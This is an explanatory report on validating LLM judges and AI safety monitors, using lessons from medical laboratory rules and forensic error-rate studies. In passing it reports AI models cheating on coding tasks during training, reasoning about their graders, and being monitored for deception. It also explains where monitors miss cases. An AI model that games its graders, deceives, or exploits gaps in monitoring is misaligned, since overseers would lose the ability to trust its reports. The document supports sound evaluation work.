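# Validating LLM judges against reference sets before their outputs are used

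## What an LLM judge is and how a classifier's errors are counted

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, used to grade or classify the output of other AI systems. The user gives the model written instructions and an item to judge, such as an answer to an exam question or the full transcript of an AI agent's task, and the model returns a verdict. Developers began using LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive. Much of what developers now publish about the quality and safety of their models is based on these verdicts.

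To count an LLM judge's mistakes, someone has to establish the correct verdicts for a set of items by other means and compare the judge's verdicts with them. Medical laboratories must make this kind of comparison before they report a new test's results. Forensic laboratories face a weaker and uneven requirement to do the same. Much of the vocabulary for describing a judge's mistakes comes from diagnostic testing.

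### Verdicts and their uses

The simplest verdict is a label. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had language models mark answers to trivia questions with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". A verdict can also be a score. An OpenAI monitor rates the behaviour of the company's GPT-5.5 coding agents for severity from 0 to 4. Or it can be a preference between two answers. In Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, a judge compares one model's answers with a baseline model's. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) note in *Neither Valid nor Reliable* that some judges also add an explanation or suggest improvements.

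The oldest use of LLM judges is scoring benchmarks. A judge marks a few hundred answers, and the developer reports the share marked correct or the share of comparisons marked as wins. Safety evaluations work similarly but test for dangerous knowledge or bad conduct. For GPT-5, OpenAI had an earlier model grade long answers to questions about biological threats, then adjusted the grader and its scoring guide after comparing its verdicts with a biosecurity expert's.

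In monitoring, a judge assesses a model's behaviour in live use rather than its answers to test questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document released with the model, the company monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers run the model with tools. The internal version of that system pages people who can stop the work. In training, a judge's verdict can serve as the reward that shapes a model's behaviour. Errors probably do the most lasting damage in training, because the model learns whatever the judge rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

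### Model, prompt, settings and output rule

Naming the model used as a judge, such as Claude or GPT, leaves out most of what determines its verdicts, including its instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of how often the model, during training, reasoned about how it would be graded. Anthropic had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, give the transcripts a yes-or-no label, and instructed it to count only cases where the task itself had not mentioned a grader. Without that instruction, the same judge would have measured reasoning about grading whether or not the task had mentioned a grader.

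Even the number scale can change a judge's scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the judge model, the criteria and the answers fixed, changed only the range of numbers the judge could use, and converted all scores to a common 0-to-100 scale. On Arena-Hard prompts, the average was 97.4 with a scale from 0 to 5 and 89.9 with a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Nobody would pick the second scale in practice, but the ordinary 0-to-10 scale gave 93.3, which is 4.1 points below the 0-to-5 result. Many neighbouring models on a leaderboard are separated by less than that.

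Changing the required output can change more verdicts. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts. In the default setup, the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. In another, it gave only the verdict, and its instructions were also shorter in other ways. The outcome (win, loss or tie) differed between the two setups on 41.6% of prompts, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% with reasoning to 43.5% without it.

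An LLM judge also includes the rule that turns the model's output into a decision. Human reviewers at OpenAI mainly read transcripts that the GPT-5.5 monitor places at severity 3 or 4. On 63 transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as borderline cases of severity 3, the monitor gave a 3 or higher 69% of the time, and a 2 or higher 98.2% of the time. Lowering the cut-off from 3 to 2 would therefore send nearly all of these cases to a reviewer. Because the output rule can change the results this much, it should be tested together with the model version, prompt and settings. The result doesn't establish how another combination using the same model would perform.

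### The two-by-two table

A reference set is a collection of items whose correct verdicts are known or have been decided independently of the judge. The method used to decide them, ideally the best one available, is the reference standard. It might be a panel of experts or a program that checks answers to mathematics problems.

Suppose a judge looks for deceptive answers in 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 really are deceptive. It catches 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 honest ones, which comes to 495. Every transcript then falls into one of four cells:

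| | Truly deceptive | Truly honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 90 (true positives, TP) | 495 (false positives, FP) | 585 |
| Judge does not flag it | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 9,405 (true negatives, TN) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of truly positive items that the judge calls positive | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 0.90 |
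| Specificity: share of truly negative items that the judge calls negative | TN / (TN + FP) | 9,405 / 9,900 = 0.95 |
| Prevalence: share of truly positive items among all items | (TP + FN) / all | 100 / 10,000 = 0.01 |
| Positive predictive value: share of positive verdicts that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 585 = 0.15 |
| Negative predictive value: share of negative verdicts that are right | TN / (TN + FN) | 9,405 / 9,415 = 0.999 |

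Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 sounds good, and yet only 15% of its flags are right. Honest transcripts outnumber deceptive ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the honest ones produces more flags than a high success rate on the deceptive ones. Written out, with Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and π for prevalence:

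positive predictive value = (Se × π) / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π))

If half of the 10,000 transcripts were deceptive, the same judge would flag 4,500 correctly and 250 incorrectly, so 95% of its flags would be right. At the original prevalence of 1%, it would need a specificity of about 0.999 for 90% of its flags to be right.

How much this matters depends on how the flags are used. A team that reads every flagged transcript has 585 to read instead of 10,000 and misses only 10 of the deceptive ones, which may be a good trade-off. A team that uses the share of transcripts flagged to estimate how often the model deceives would get 5.85%, which is nearly six times too high. If each flag led to a penalty in training, most of the penalties would fall on honest behaviour.

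Benchmark scores bend in a similar way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected share of answers that a judge marks correct when the true share is θ:

expected score = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp)

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. A model that truly answers 50% of questions correctly will score about 60%, and a model that truly answers 90% correctly will score about 84%. The weak model looks better than it is, the strong one looks worse, and a real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24. (Someone who knows both error rates can work backwards to the true share.)

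OpenAI ran a monitor over conversations representative of real use, reading the reasoning that its models write out before they answer. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from the model o3 and about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version. On an internal labelled dataset, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. The 81% may not apply to the flags in real use, because precision depends on how common deception is, and the labelled dataset probably had a different mix of conversations. If half of the dataset's conversations had been deceptive, these estimates would imply that the monitor flagged about 20% of the honest ones. The rate in real use must have been much lower, since the monitor flagged only 2.1% of all the GPT-5 responses. Either deceptive conversations made up less than about a tenth of the dataset, or its honest conversations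 were harder to judge than ordinary ones.

The same reasoning shows that some judges in use must be far more specific than the one in the example. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, Anthropic found successful cheating in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes on a large family of coding tasks. Even if all of those findings were wrong, the judge's false-positive rate on these episodes could be no higher than about 0.06%. But a low flag rate does not limit how many cases the judge misses. A judge that never flagged anything would have perfect specificity and a sensitivity of zero. Reading the flagged transcripts will not reveal the misses, because they are all among the unflagged transcripts.

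### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Many studies report only how often the judge and the reference standard agree. In the example, they agree on 9,495 of 10,000 transcripts, or about 95%. But a judge that called every transcript honest would agree with the reference standard on 99% and still be useless, because it would miss every dishonest transcript.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the standard formula:

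κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, p_e, is what the two raters would reach if each kept its own overall rate of positive verdicts but handed them out at random. In the example the judge calls 5.85% of transcripts deceptive and the reference standard calls 1% deceptive, so

p_e = (0.0585 × 0.01) + (0.9415 × 0.99) ≈ 0.933

and κ = (0.9495 − 0.933) / (1 − 0.933), which comes to about 0.25 with unrounded figures. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judge that calls everything honest gets exactly 0.

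Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study in which raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59. Norman and colleagues compared 21 LLM judges with human raters on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. For every judge, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa. Chance agreement probably explains only part of that gap, because their raw figure leaves out the pairs that humans called ties.

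An overall kappa can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three LLM judges assessed chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas against a human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall, but from 0.34 to 1.00 on the seven individual criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion. Kappa itself has well-documented flaws. It also does not distinguish misses from false alarms, so it cannot replace sensitivity and specificity where one error is worse than the other.

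### Reliability and validity

A method is reliable if it gives the same verdict when repeated on the same item, and valid if its verdicts measure what they are meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, which treats random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity. Averaging over many repetitions reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

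LLM judges are less repeatable than many users may assume. Yorke reran the default setup unchanged at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's output. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled in the average. This may not matter much for ranking two models, but it matters a good deal to anyone who uses a single verdict as a training label or as grounds for a safety review.

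However, high repeatability does not prove quality. When Yorke's judge gave its verdict without reasoning, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun, but it also called more than twice as many ties, and rerunning alone cannot show which setup was closer to the truth.

Norman and colleagues found that two of their judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, where 1 would mean identical verdicts every time. Both also favoured answers by position. When a judge sees every pair in both orders, each position should win half the time, and these two were off by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable, even though its verdicts would not depend on what the answers said.

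Agreement among several judges has the same weakness, because they can share a bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians on a sample of 50 items. The two clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.47), so this doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, but it shows why the quality of the reference standard matters as much as the judge's.

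A developer can measure a judge's reliability by running it twice. Validity is harder to measure because sensitivity and specificity both require known answers. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that research on LLM judges has concentrated on reliability. Other fields have long had rules about known answers, which raises three questions. What must medical and forensic laboratories show about a method before they report its results? Do the reasons for those requirements apply to LLM judges? What should a developer do without known answers to test a judge against?

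## What a diagnostic test must show before results are reported

In the United States, two federal agencies share most of the oversight of diagnostic tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the tests that manufacturers sell, while the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates the laboratories that run them, under a 1988 law called the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). A manufacturer has to show that its test works, and each laboratory then has to show that the test works when its own staff run it. For most tests, neither agency sets a fixed numerical minimum for performance.

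### The manufacturer's study

FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives non-binding advice to companies applying to sell tests with a yes-or-no result. Its main recommendation is to compare the new test with a reference standard, using people from the population the test is intended for.

FDA takes its definition of a reference standard from STARD, a set of guidelines for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy. Under that definition, the standard divides the population into people who have the condition and people who don't, without using the result of the new test. It can combine several methods. In one of FDA's examples, the standard for the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* may combine a culture, a tissue examination and a test for an enzyme that the bacterium makes. The rule for combining the three results is part of the standard.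 Professional opinion and practice determine which method counts as the best available, so a reference standard can be wrong about some patients. If it is wrong about more than a negligible share, FDA wants to discuss the choice before the study begins.

The intended-use population is the people the manufacturer intends the test for. A company selling a heart-attack test for patients with chest pain should study patients with chest pain, including the many who turn out to have something else. It could also try the test on healthy volunteers, but they are easier to classify and would make the test look better than it is. FDA therefore recommends reporting those results separately and not calling them "specificity". FDA also recommends studying the final version of the test, used according to its final instructions.

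The FDA guidance includes a worked example with 220 people, of whom 51 have the condition and 169 do not. The new test is positive for 44 of the 51, for an estimated sensitivity of 86.3%, and negative for 168 of the 169, for an estimated specificity of 99.4%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 74.3% to 93.2%, because only 51 people have the condition. The interval for specificity is 96.7% to 99.9%. FDA recommends reporting the raw fractions along with the percentages and intervals, and accounting for everyone the company planned to test, everyone it tested and everyone it left out.

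The guidance has no rule for deciding whether 86.3% is good enough. That depends on what doctors would do with a negative result, and FDA usually decides test by test. Rapid influenza tests that detect viral proteins are one exception, because federal rules set minimum figures for them. When compared with a molecular test, a rapid test must agree on at least 80% of the positives, and the lower end of the confidence interval must be at least 70%.

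FDA warns companies against simply dropping a diagnostic test's unclear results. It suggests calculating performance twice, once with those results counted as positive and once with them counted as negative. It would be easy to make the same mistake with ties and unreadable answers from an LLM judge.

The other practice is discrepant resolution, which means rechecking only the cases where the new test and an imperfect comparison method disagree, and then correcting the table. Suppose a judge and a human labeller agree on 180 of 200 transcripts. An expert reviews the other 20 and sides with the judge on 12 of them. The corrected labels raise the judge's measured accuracy from 90% to 96% (192 of 200). This procedure could not have lowered the figure, because nobody checked the 180 transcripts on which the judge and the labeller might both have been wrong. FDA's solution is to apply the reference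 standard to at least some of the agreed cases too, and to adjust the calculation for the cases left out. Where no reference standard exists, FDA wants companies to report agreement with another method and not to call it sensitivity or specificity.

### Verification and establishment in the laboratory

A laboratory cannot rely on the manufacturer's study alone. *Analytic Systems*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), sets out the laboratory's own duties. These apply to every laboratory that runs tests other than the simplest ones, which CLIA exempts.

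If a laboratory introduces an FDA-cleared or FDA-approved test without changing it, it must verify that it can match the manufacturer's performance figures. If it modifies such a test, builds its own, follows a textbook method or buys a test that has no performance figures, it must establish the figures itself, which is a form of validation. In either case, it must finish and document the work before it reports a patient's result.

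| Characteristic | What it means | Unmodified FDA-cleared or approved test | In-house or modified test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How close results are to the true value | Match the manufacturer | Establish |
| Precision | How close repeated results are to each other | Match the manufacturer | Establish |
| Reportable range | The span of values over which results are reliable | Match the manufacturer | Establish |
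| Reference intervals | Normal values | Check that they suit the laboratory's patients | Establish |
| Analytical sensitivity | The smallest amount that the test can detect | No separate duty | Establish |
| Analytical specificity | Whether other substances interfere | No separate duty | Establish |
| Other characteristics | Anything else needed for the test to perform | No separate duty | Establish |

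The duties in the last column apply only where they make sense for the test in question.

The rule sets no minimum number of samples or level of accuracy. A laboratory using a purchased test must obtain performance "comparable" to the manufacturer's figures, so those figures serve as the acceptance criterion. There are no outside figures to match for an in-house test, and the laboratory has to decide what is acceptable. The rule exempts any test the laboratory was using before April 24, 2003.

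"Analytical sensitivity" is easy to confuse with the sensitivity calculated from a two-by-two table. A blood test might detect a tiny amount of a protein and still be a poor guide to disease, because many healthy people have the protein too. CLIA mostly concerns whether the test measures the protein correctly. It does not expressly require a laboratory to show that the protein indicates the disease, which is known as clinical validity. Similarly, an LLM judge might reliably detect whether an answer contains citations, as instructed, while the developer uses its verdicts to measure whether the answer is true.

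If AI developers followed CLIA's rule on modified tests, anyone who rewrote a published LLM judge's prompt would have to measure the judge's performance again. Yorke's results with GPT-4.1 suggest this would be sensible.

### Calibration and control items

A test that passes verification can fail later because reagents spoil, instruments drift and operators make mistakes. CLIA therefore requires two kinds of ongoing checks.

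Calibration uses materials with known values to set an instrument's readings. The laboratory must verify the calibration at least every six months, using a low, a middle and a high value. It must repeat this check after major maintenance, and when control results shift and it can't find the cause by other checks. It must also repeat the check after a complete change of reagents, unless it can show that a new batch doesn't affect its results.

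Controls are samples with known answers that the laboratory runs alongside patients' samples. On each day of patient testing, a test with a yes-or-no result needs one positive and one negative control, and a test that reports a quantity needs two controls of different concentrations. Tests that copy genetic material before detecting it can give a false negative when something in the sample blocks the copying. Where this is a significant problem, the laboratory must include a control that can reveal it. Gram stains, which make bacteria visible under a microscope, need controls only once in each week of use. Daily controls are the default, but CMS also lets laboratories replace much of the daily schedule with a quality-control plan based on their own assessment of the risks.

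Several details in the eCFR keep these checks honest:

- Staff must test controls in the same manner as patients' samples. A control that received special care would not reveal mistakes in routine work.
- The laboratory must rotate control testing among all the operators who perform the test.
- If a laboratory uses calibration material as a control, it must come from a different batch than the one used to calibrate the test or set its cut-off. Otherwise an error in that batch could go unnoticed.
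- After a complete change of reagents, major maintenance or the replacement of a critical part, the laboratory must run controls before it resumes patient testing.

The most important rule is that control results must meet the acceptance criteria before the laboratory reports patients' results. If the positive control comes back negative, the laboratory has to hold the day's results until it has dealt with the problem.

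The laboratory still has to choose those criteria, and for tests that report a quantity, narrower limits catch more errors but also cause more false alarms. Laboratories commonly run a control many times, calculate its mean and standard deviation, and accept later results within two or three standard deviations of the mean. Suppose the results follow a normal distribution and the laboratory runs two independent controls a day. Limits of two standard deviations will cause a false alarm on about 9% of days, and limits of three on about 0.5%. But if the instrument drifts by two standard deviations, the narrower limits have about a 75% chance of catching it on a given day, while the wider ones have only about a 29% chance. CLIA requires the laboratory to define the mean, the standard deviation or similar statistics for each batch of control material, but lets the laboratory choose the limits.

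Daily controls can catch a failed reagent or a contaminated batch, but they can't replace the original validation study because one positive and one negative control are far too few to estimate sensitivity or specificity.

When no control material exists for a test, CLIA requires the laboratory to have "an alternative mechanism" for detecting immediate errors and monitoring the test over time, and to document how that mechanism performs. The rule doesn't specify the mechanism. A laboratory might split a sample and send half to another laboratory, or have a second person read the same slide.

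### Proficiency testing

A laboratory chooses its own controls and knows the correct results in advance, so proficiency testing adds an outside check. An approved organisation sends samples to many laboratories without revealing the contents, then grades their answers. More than 36,000 laboratories were taking part in 2019, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS and CDC Rule would update proficiency testing requirements for CLIA laboratories* (2019).

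CLIA does set general pass marks here. For most of the tests on CMS's list, laboratories receive five samples three times a year and must get at least four right (80%). For ABO blood groups, Rh typing and compatibility testing before transfusions, the pass mark is 100%, since one mistake can kill a patient. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, has performed "unsuccessfully", and CMS can then require training or, after repeated failures, make the laboratory stop offering the test. Staff must treat the samples like patients' samples, and may not send them to another laboratory or compare answers before the deadline.

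The rules also define a correct answer for quantities such as blood glucose. Since 2025, they have required a glucose result to be within 8% or 6 milligrams per decilitre of the target, whichever is greater. The target is often the average of the participating laboratories' results after the organiser removes outliers, so an error that most laboratories shared could go undetected.

Five samples make for a coarse test. If a laboratory has a probability p of getting each sample right, and its errors are independent, its chance of passing a round is

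p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

A laboratory that gets 90% of samples right will pass about 92% of proficiency testing rounds. One that gets 80% right will pass about 74%, and has only about a 17% chance of failing at least two rounds out of three. Proficiency testing is therefore much better at finding laboratories with serious problems than at separating good ones from mediocre ones.

The scheme for cervical smears is probably the closest to testing an LLM judge, because it grades people rather than instruments. Each person who examines the smears must take an annual test of ten slides and score at least 90%. Some mistakes lose more points than others, and calling a single slide normal when it shows cancer or a high-grade precancerous change is enough to fail the test.

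Many tests are not on CMS's list, including a large share of specialised in-house tests. Laboratories must check the accuracy of unlisted tests at least twice a year, using a method they choose.

### Tests that laboratories build for themselves

A laboratory-developed test is one that a laboratory designs and uses in-house. The same laboratory chooses the acceptance criterion, runs the validation study and then reports patients' results to doctors. An AI developer that grades its own models with an LLM judge it wrote is in much the same position, except that no equivalent of CLIA applies to it.

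FDA had long maintained that it could regulate these tests as medical devices, but it generally chose not to. In May 2024 it issued a rule to change that. According to FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), the rule added a few words to the definition of diagnostic products so that it expressly covered products made by laboratories. An analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026), says laboratories would have faced FDA review of their tests before use, manufacturing-style quality requirements and a duty to report harmful events.

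A trade association for laboratories sued. On March 31, 2025, Judge Sean Jordan of a federal court in Texas struck down the rule, holding that these tests are professional services, which the law on medical devices does not cover. In *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, Papagiannopoulos describes the decision as having sweeping implications for laboratories and patients. FDA did not appeal, and it restored the old wording in September 2025.

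The court decided who had the authority to regulate the tests and did not find that outside review would be useless. When FDA restored the old wording, it estimated that losing the 2024 rule would save about $1.4 billion a year but forgo about $3.7 billion in benefits. These estimates are very uncertain, ranging from $0.7 billion to $3.9 billion for the savings and from $1.0 billion to $11.8 billion for the benefits, so the rule might have cost more than it was worth. FDA also left out any effect on innovation.

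In-house tests still have to meet the CLIA requirements, including establishing performance before reporting results. Most don't need anyone outside the laboratory to approve that evidence first, but New York's state programme reviews certain in-house tests before use. Arnold & Porter note that this review covers clinical validity as well as analytical performance. FDA also continues to regulate test kits and components that companies sell to laboratories, and some software that interprets results.

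Laboratories argue that the existing system works. AMP (2026), an association of molecular pathologists, told CMS that in-house molecular tests had performed excellently in proficiency testing for a decade or more. Its members develop these tests, so it has an interest in the outcome, but if the tests were often inaccurate, proficiency testing should have exposed at least the worst of them. However, good results mainly show that laboratories can detect a genetic variant in a sample, not that the variant predicts how a patient will respond to treatment.

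The rules may change again. In May 2026 Representative Neal Dunn introduced a bill that would place in-house tests under CMS and strengthen the CLIA requirements for them. It would also require CMS to create a public database of the tests' performance and validation, according to *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026), from the pathologists' society ASCP. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the bill covers only tests used by the laboratory that developed them, or by other laboratories under the same ownership or within a public health network. A protocol sold to unrelated laboratories would not be covered and might need FDA review.

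CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are also considering an update to CLIA. In July 2026, without changing any requirements, they asked laboratories how they establish and document the performance of in-house and modified tests. According to Mondaq's *The Future Of Lab Compliance*, they also asked how laboratories validate and monitor AI tools that help interpret results, such as tissue slides.

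Another CMS proposal would loosen the rules by letting scientists with doctorates but no board certification direct laboratories that perform complex tests. ADLM (2026), an association for laboratory medicine, opposes it. The director's competence matters a good deal under CLIA because the director must approve the laboratory's procedures and the law leaves many acceptance criteria to the laboratory.

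### An international standard

Many laboratories outside the United States follow ISO 15189, an international standard for medical laboratories. It is voluntary in some countries, but French law requires accreditation to it. The standard makes the same basic distinction as CLIA. A laboratory must verify a method that someone else has already validated, and must validate any method it has developed, modified or used outside the original scope.

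ISO 15189 requires more explicitly that the performance a laboratory confirms be relevant to the medical decisions that depend on the test. But like CLIA, it sets no general minimum for accuracy, sensitivity or specificity. It also requires control procedures and participation in outside comparisons similar to proficiency testing. Where no suitable comparison scheme exists, the laboratory must monitor the method another way, such as by exchanging samples with other laboratories, and justify its choice.

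## What a forensic method must show before it is used in court

No federal law regulates American forensic laboratories the way CLIA regulates medical ones. A judge decides whether a jury may hear a forensic result, usually after the laboratory has produced it. In federal courts the judge applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires an expert to use reliable principles and methods and to apply them reliably to the facts of the case. The rule doesn't mention tests against known answers or error rates. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider, and a method's error rate is only one of them.

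The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, tried to define what "reliable" should mean. Its report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) covers methods in which an examiner compares a sample from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint or a bullet, with a sample from a known source and decides whether they match. PCAST set out scientific criteria and left admissibility to the courts.

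### Foundational validity and validity as applied

A method has foundational validity, in PCAST's terms, if studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner in a particular case was able to use it reliably and did so.

DNA analysis shows why a court needs evidence both that a method is valid and that the laboratory applied it correctly. Two people are very unlikely to share a full DNA profile, and PCAST found the method foundationally valid for samples from one person or a simple mixture of two. But a technician can still implicate the wrong person by swapping two tubes or contaminating a sample, and PCAST notes that such failures may be hundreds of times more common than chance matches.

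A fingerprint examiner's expectations can also bias the result. FBI scientists found that in more than 90% of identifications, examiners changed the features they had marked in the crime-scene print after seeing the apparently matching one. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly matched a print to an innocent man, and an international committee blamed the mistake partly on confirmation bias. PCAST therefore wants examiners to document the crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's. It also wants them to pass rigorous proficiency tests, disclose what else they knew about the case, and check that the print is similar in quality to those in the validation studies.

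PCAST says that experience, certification and accreditation cannot replace foundational validity. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the unit made one error in 11 million cases, because it had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of only one mistake. This assumed that every mistake had come to light. In casework nobody has the correct answers to check against, so an undiscovered error cannot be told apart from a correct identification.

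### Why PCAST wanted black-box studies

Some forensic methods consist of steps so well defined that a machine, or a person using little or no judgement, could carry them out. Researchers can test each step separately. But an examiner comparing fingerprints or bullets decides which features matter and how much similarity is enough. The firearms examiners' professional association tells its members to declare a match when two sets of marks are in "sufficient agreement". PCAST calls this circular, because the association defines sufficient agreement by the examiner's conviction that the marks are extremely unlikely to have come from different sources.

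When the rule exists only in the examiner's head, researchers can test only the answers. In a black-box study, many examiners judge many pairs of samples whose true sources the researchers know, and the researchers count the errors without asking how anyone reached a decision. PCAST's criteria for these studies resemble FDA's advice on diagnostic tests, with more emphasis on independence:

- The study has enough examiners and samples to estimate the error rates, and the samples resemble those in real cases.
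- Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with knows the correct answers.
- The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance.
- The people who run or oversee the study have no stake in the outcome.
- Other scientists can obtain the data, software and results.
- Several studies by separate groups reach similar conclusions.

A poorly designed study can make a method look far more accurate than it is. In four firearms studies that PCAST reviewed, examiners received bullets or cartridge cases together with samples from every gun that could have fired them. Anyone who always picked the closest match would have got a perfect score. Only 0.02% of the definite answers were wrong. In another study, two of the 15 items came from a gun that was missing from the set, as can happen in a real case. On those two items, examiners gave 188 correct exclusions, 138 inconclusive answers and 4 false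 identifications, so about 2% of the definite answers were wrong, roughly 100 times the rate in the first four studies.

### The FBI fingerprint study

Police had used fingerprints for more than a century before anyone ran a large study of examiners' accuracy. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports such a study by the FBI Laboratory and Noblis, a non-profit research organisation. The 169 examiners each received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 of the pairs and from different fingers in the other 224. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, the researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for prints that looked alike.

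The examiners first decided whether the crime-scene print was good enough to use. If it was, they chose identification (same source), exclusion (different sources) or "inconclusive". They rejected the print at the first step in 23% of their 17,121 decisions.

The examiners made 6 false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the same-finger pairs, so the false-negative rate was much higher. Five examiners made all the false identifications, while 85% made at least one false exclusion. Ulery and colleagues attribute part of this difference to a professional culture that treats false identifications as the more serious error.

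No two examiners made the same false identification, so a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would probably have caught most of these errors. Laboratories often have a second examiner check identifications, but that examiner sometimes knows the first one's answer. PCAST warned that the error rate in casework could be higher, because most of the participants were volunteers and all of them knew they were being tested.

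PCAST recalculated the false-positive rate without the inconclusive answers and got 1 in 604, with an upper confidence bound of 1 in 306. A study by another crime laboratory gave 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18. PCAST still judged fingerprint analysis to be foundationally valid, provided that experts report these figures. But the two estimates differ by a factor of 25, which is a good reason to run more studies.

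The FBI has since repeated the exercise with a newer and larger database that produces closer lookalikes. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners gave 14,224 responses. They made false identifications in 0.2% of responses to different-finger pairs and false exclusions in 4.2% of responses to same-finger pairs. These percentages include responses in which examiners rejected a print as unusable. Without those, the false-exclusion rate is about 5%, still lower than in 2011. One examiner made most of the false identifications, and the 0.2% rate would have been noticeably lower without that person.

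### A firearms study and three error rates

PCAST found only one well-designed black-box study of firearms analysis, in which the Ames Laboratory, a US government lab, tested 218 examiners. PCAST required more than one such study, so it concluded that firearms analysis fell short of foundational validity.

The FBI Laboratory then ran a larger study, reported in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022). In it, 173 volunteer examiners made 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases. For each comparison, an examiner received one questioned item and two items fired from a known gun, which may or may not have fired the questioned item. All three items came from the same make and model of gun. The researchers chose guns and steel ammunition that leave poor or misleadingly similar marks, and excluded examiners who worked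 with the FBI.

After removing unsuitable items and unclear records, the results for bullets were:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
| Different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |

Monson and colleagues divide the 20 false identifications by all 2,842 different-gun comparisons, which gives 0.7%. Under PCAST's approach, the inconclusive answers drop out and the rate is 20 out of 981, or 2.0%. If every inconclusive answer counts as an error, the rate is 1,881 out of 2,842, or 66%. The cartridge cases and the Ames study show the same pattern:

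| How inconclusive answers count | FBI study, bullets | FBI study, cartridge cases | Ames study, cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not as errors | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Left out | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| As errors | 66.2% | 51.5% | 34.8% |

The false-negative rate changes less. For bullets, it is 2.9% if inconclusive answers stay in the total, 3.7% if they are left out, and 23% if they count as errors.

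Examiners' error rates also vary widely around these averages. About 80% of the participants made no errors on bullets, but one wrongly matched 4 of 18 bullets from different guns. In the Ames study, 5 of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. A low average error rate does little to protect a defendant whose examiner is among the worst few, so PCAST wants proficiency testing of individual examiners as well as studies of the method.

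### The dispute over inconclusive answers

Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive answer can't be an error because it makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet. Bullets arrive crushed, corroded or with hardly any marks, and an examiner who had to choose would make more false identifications. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, defend a similar approach in their handwriting study, which counted inconclusive answers as neither errors nor correct answers.

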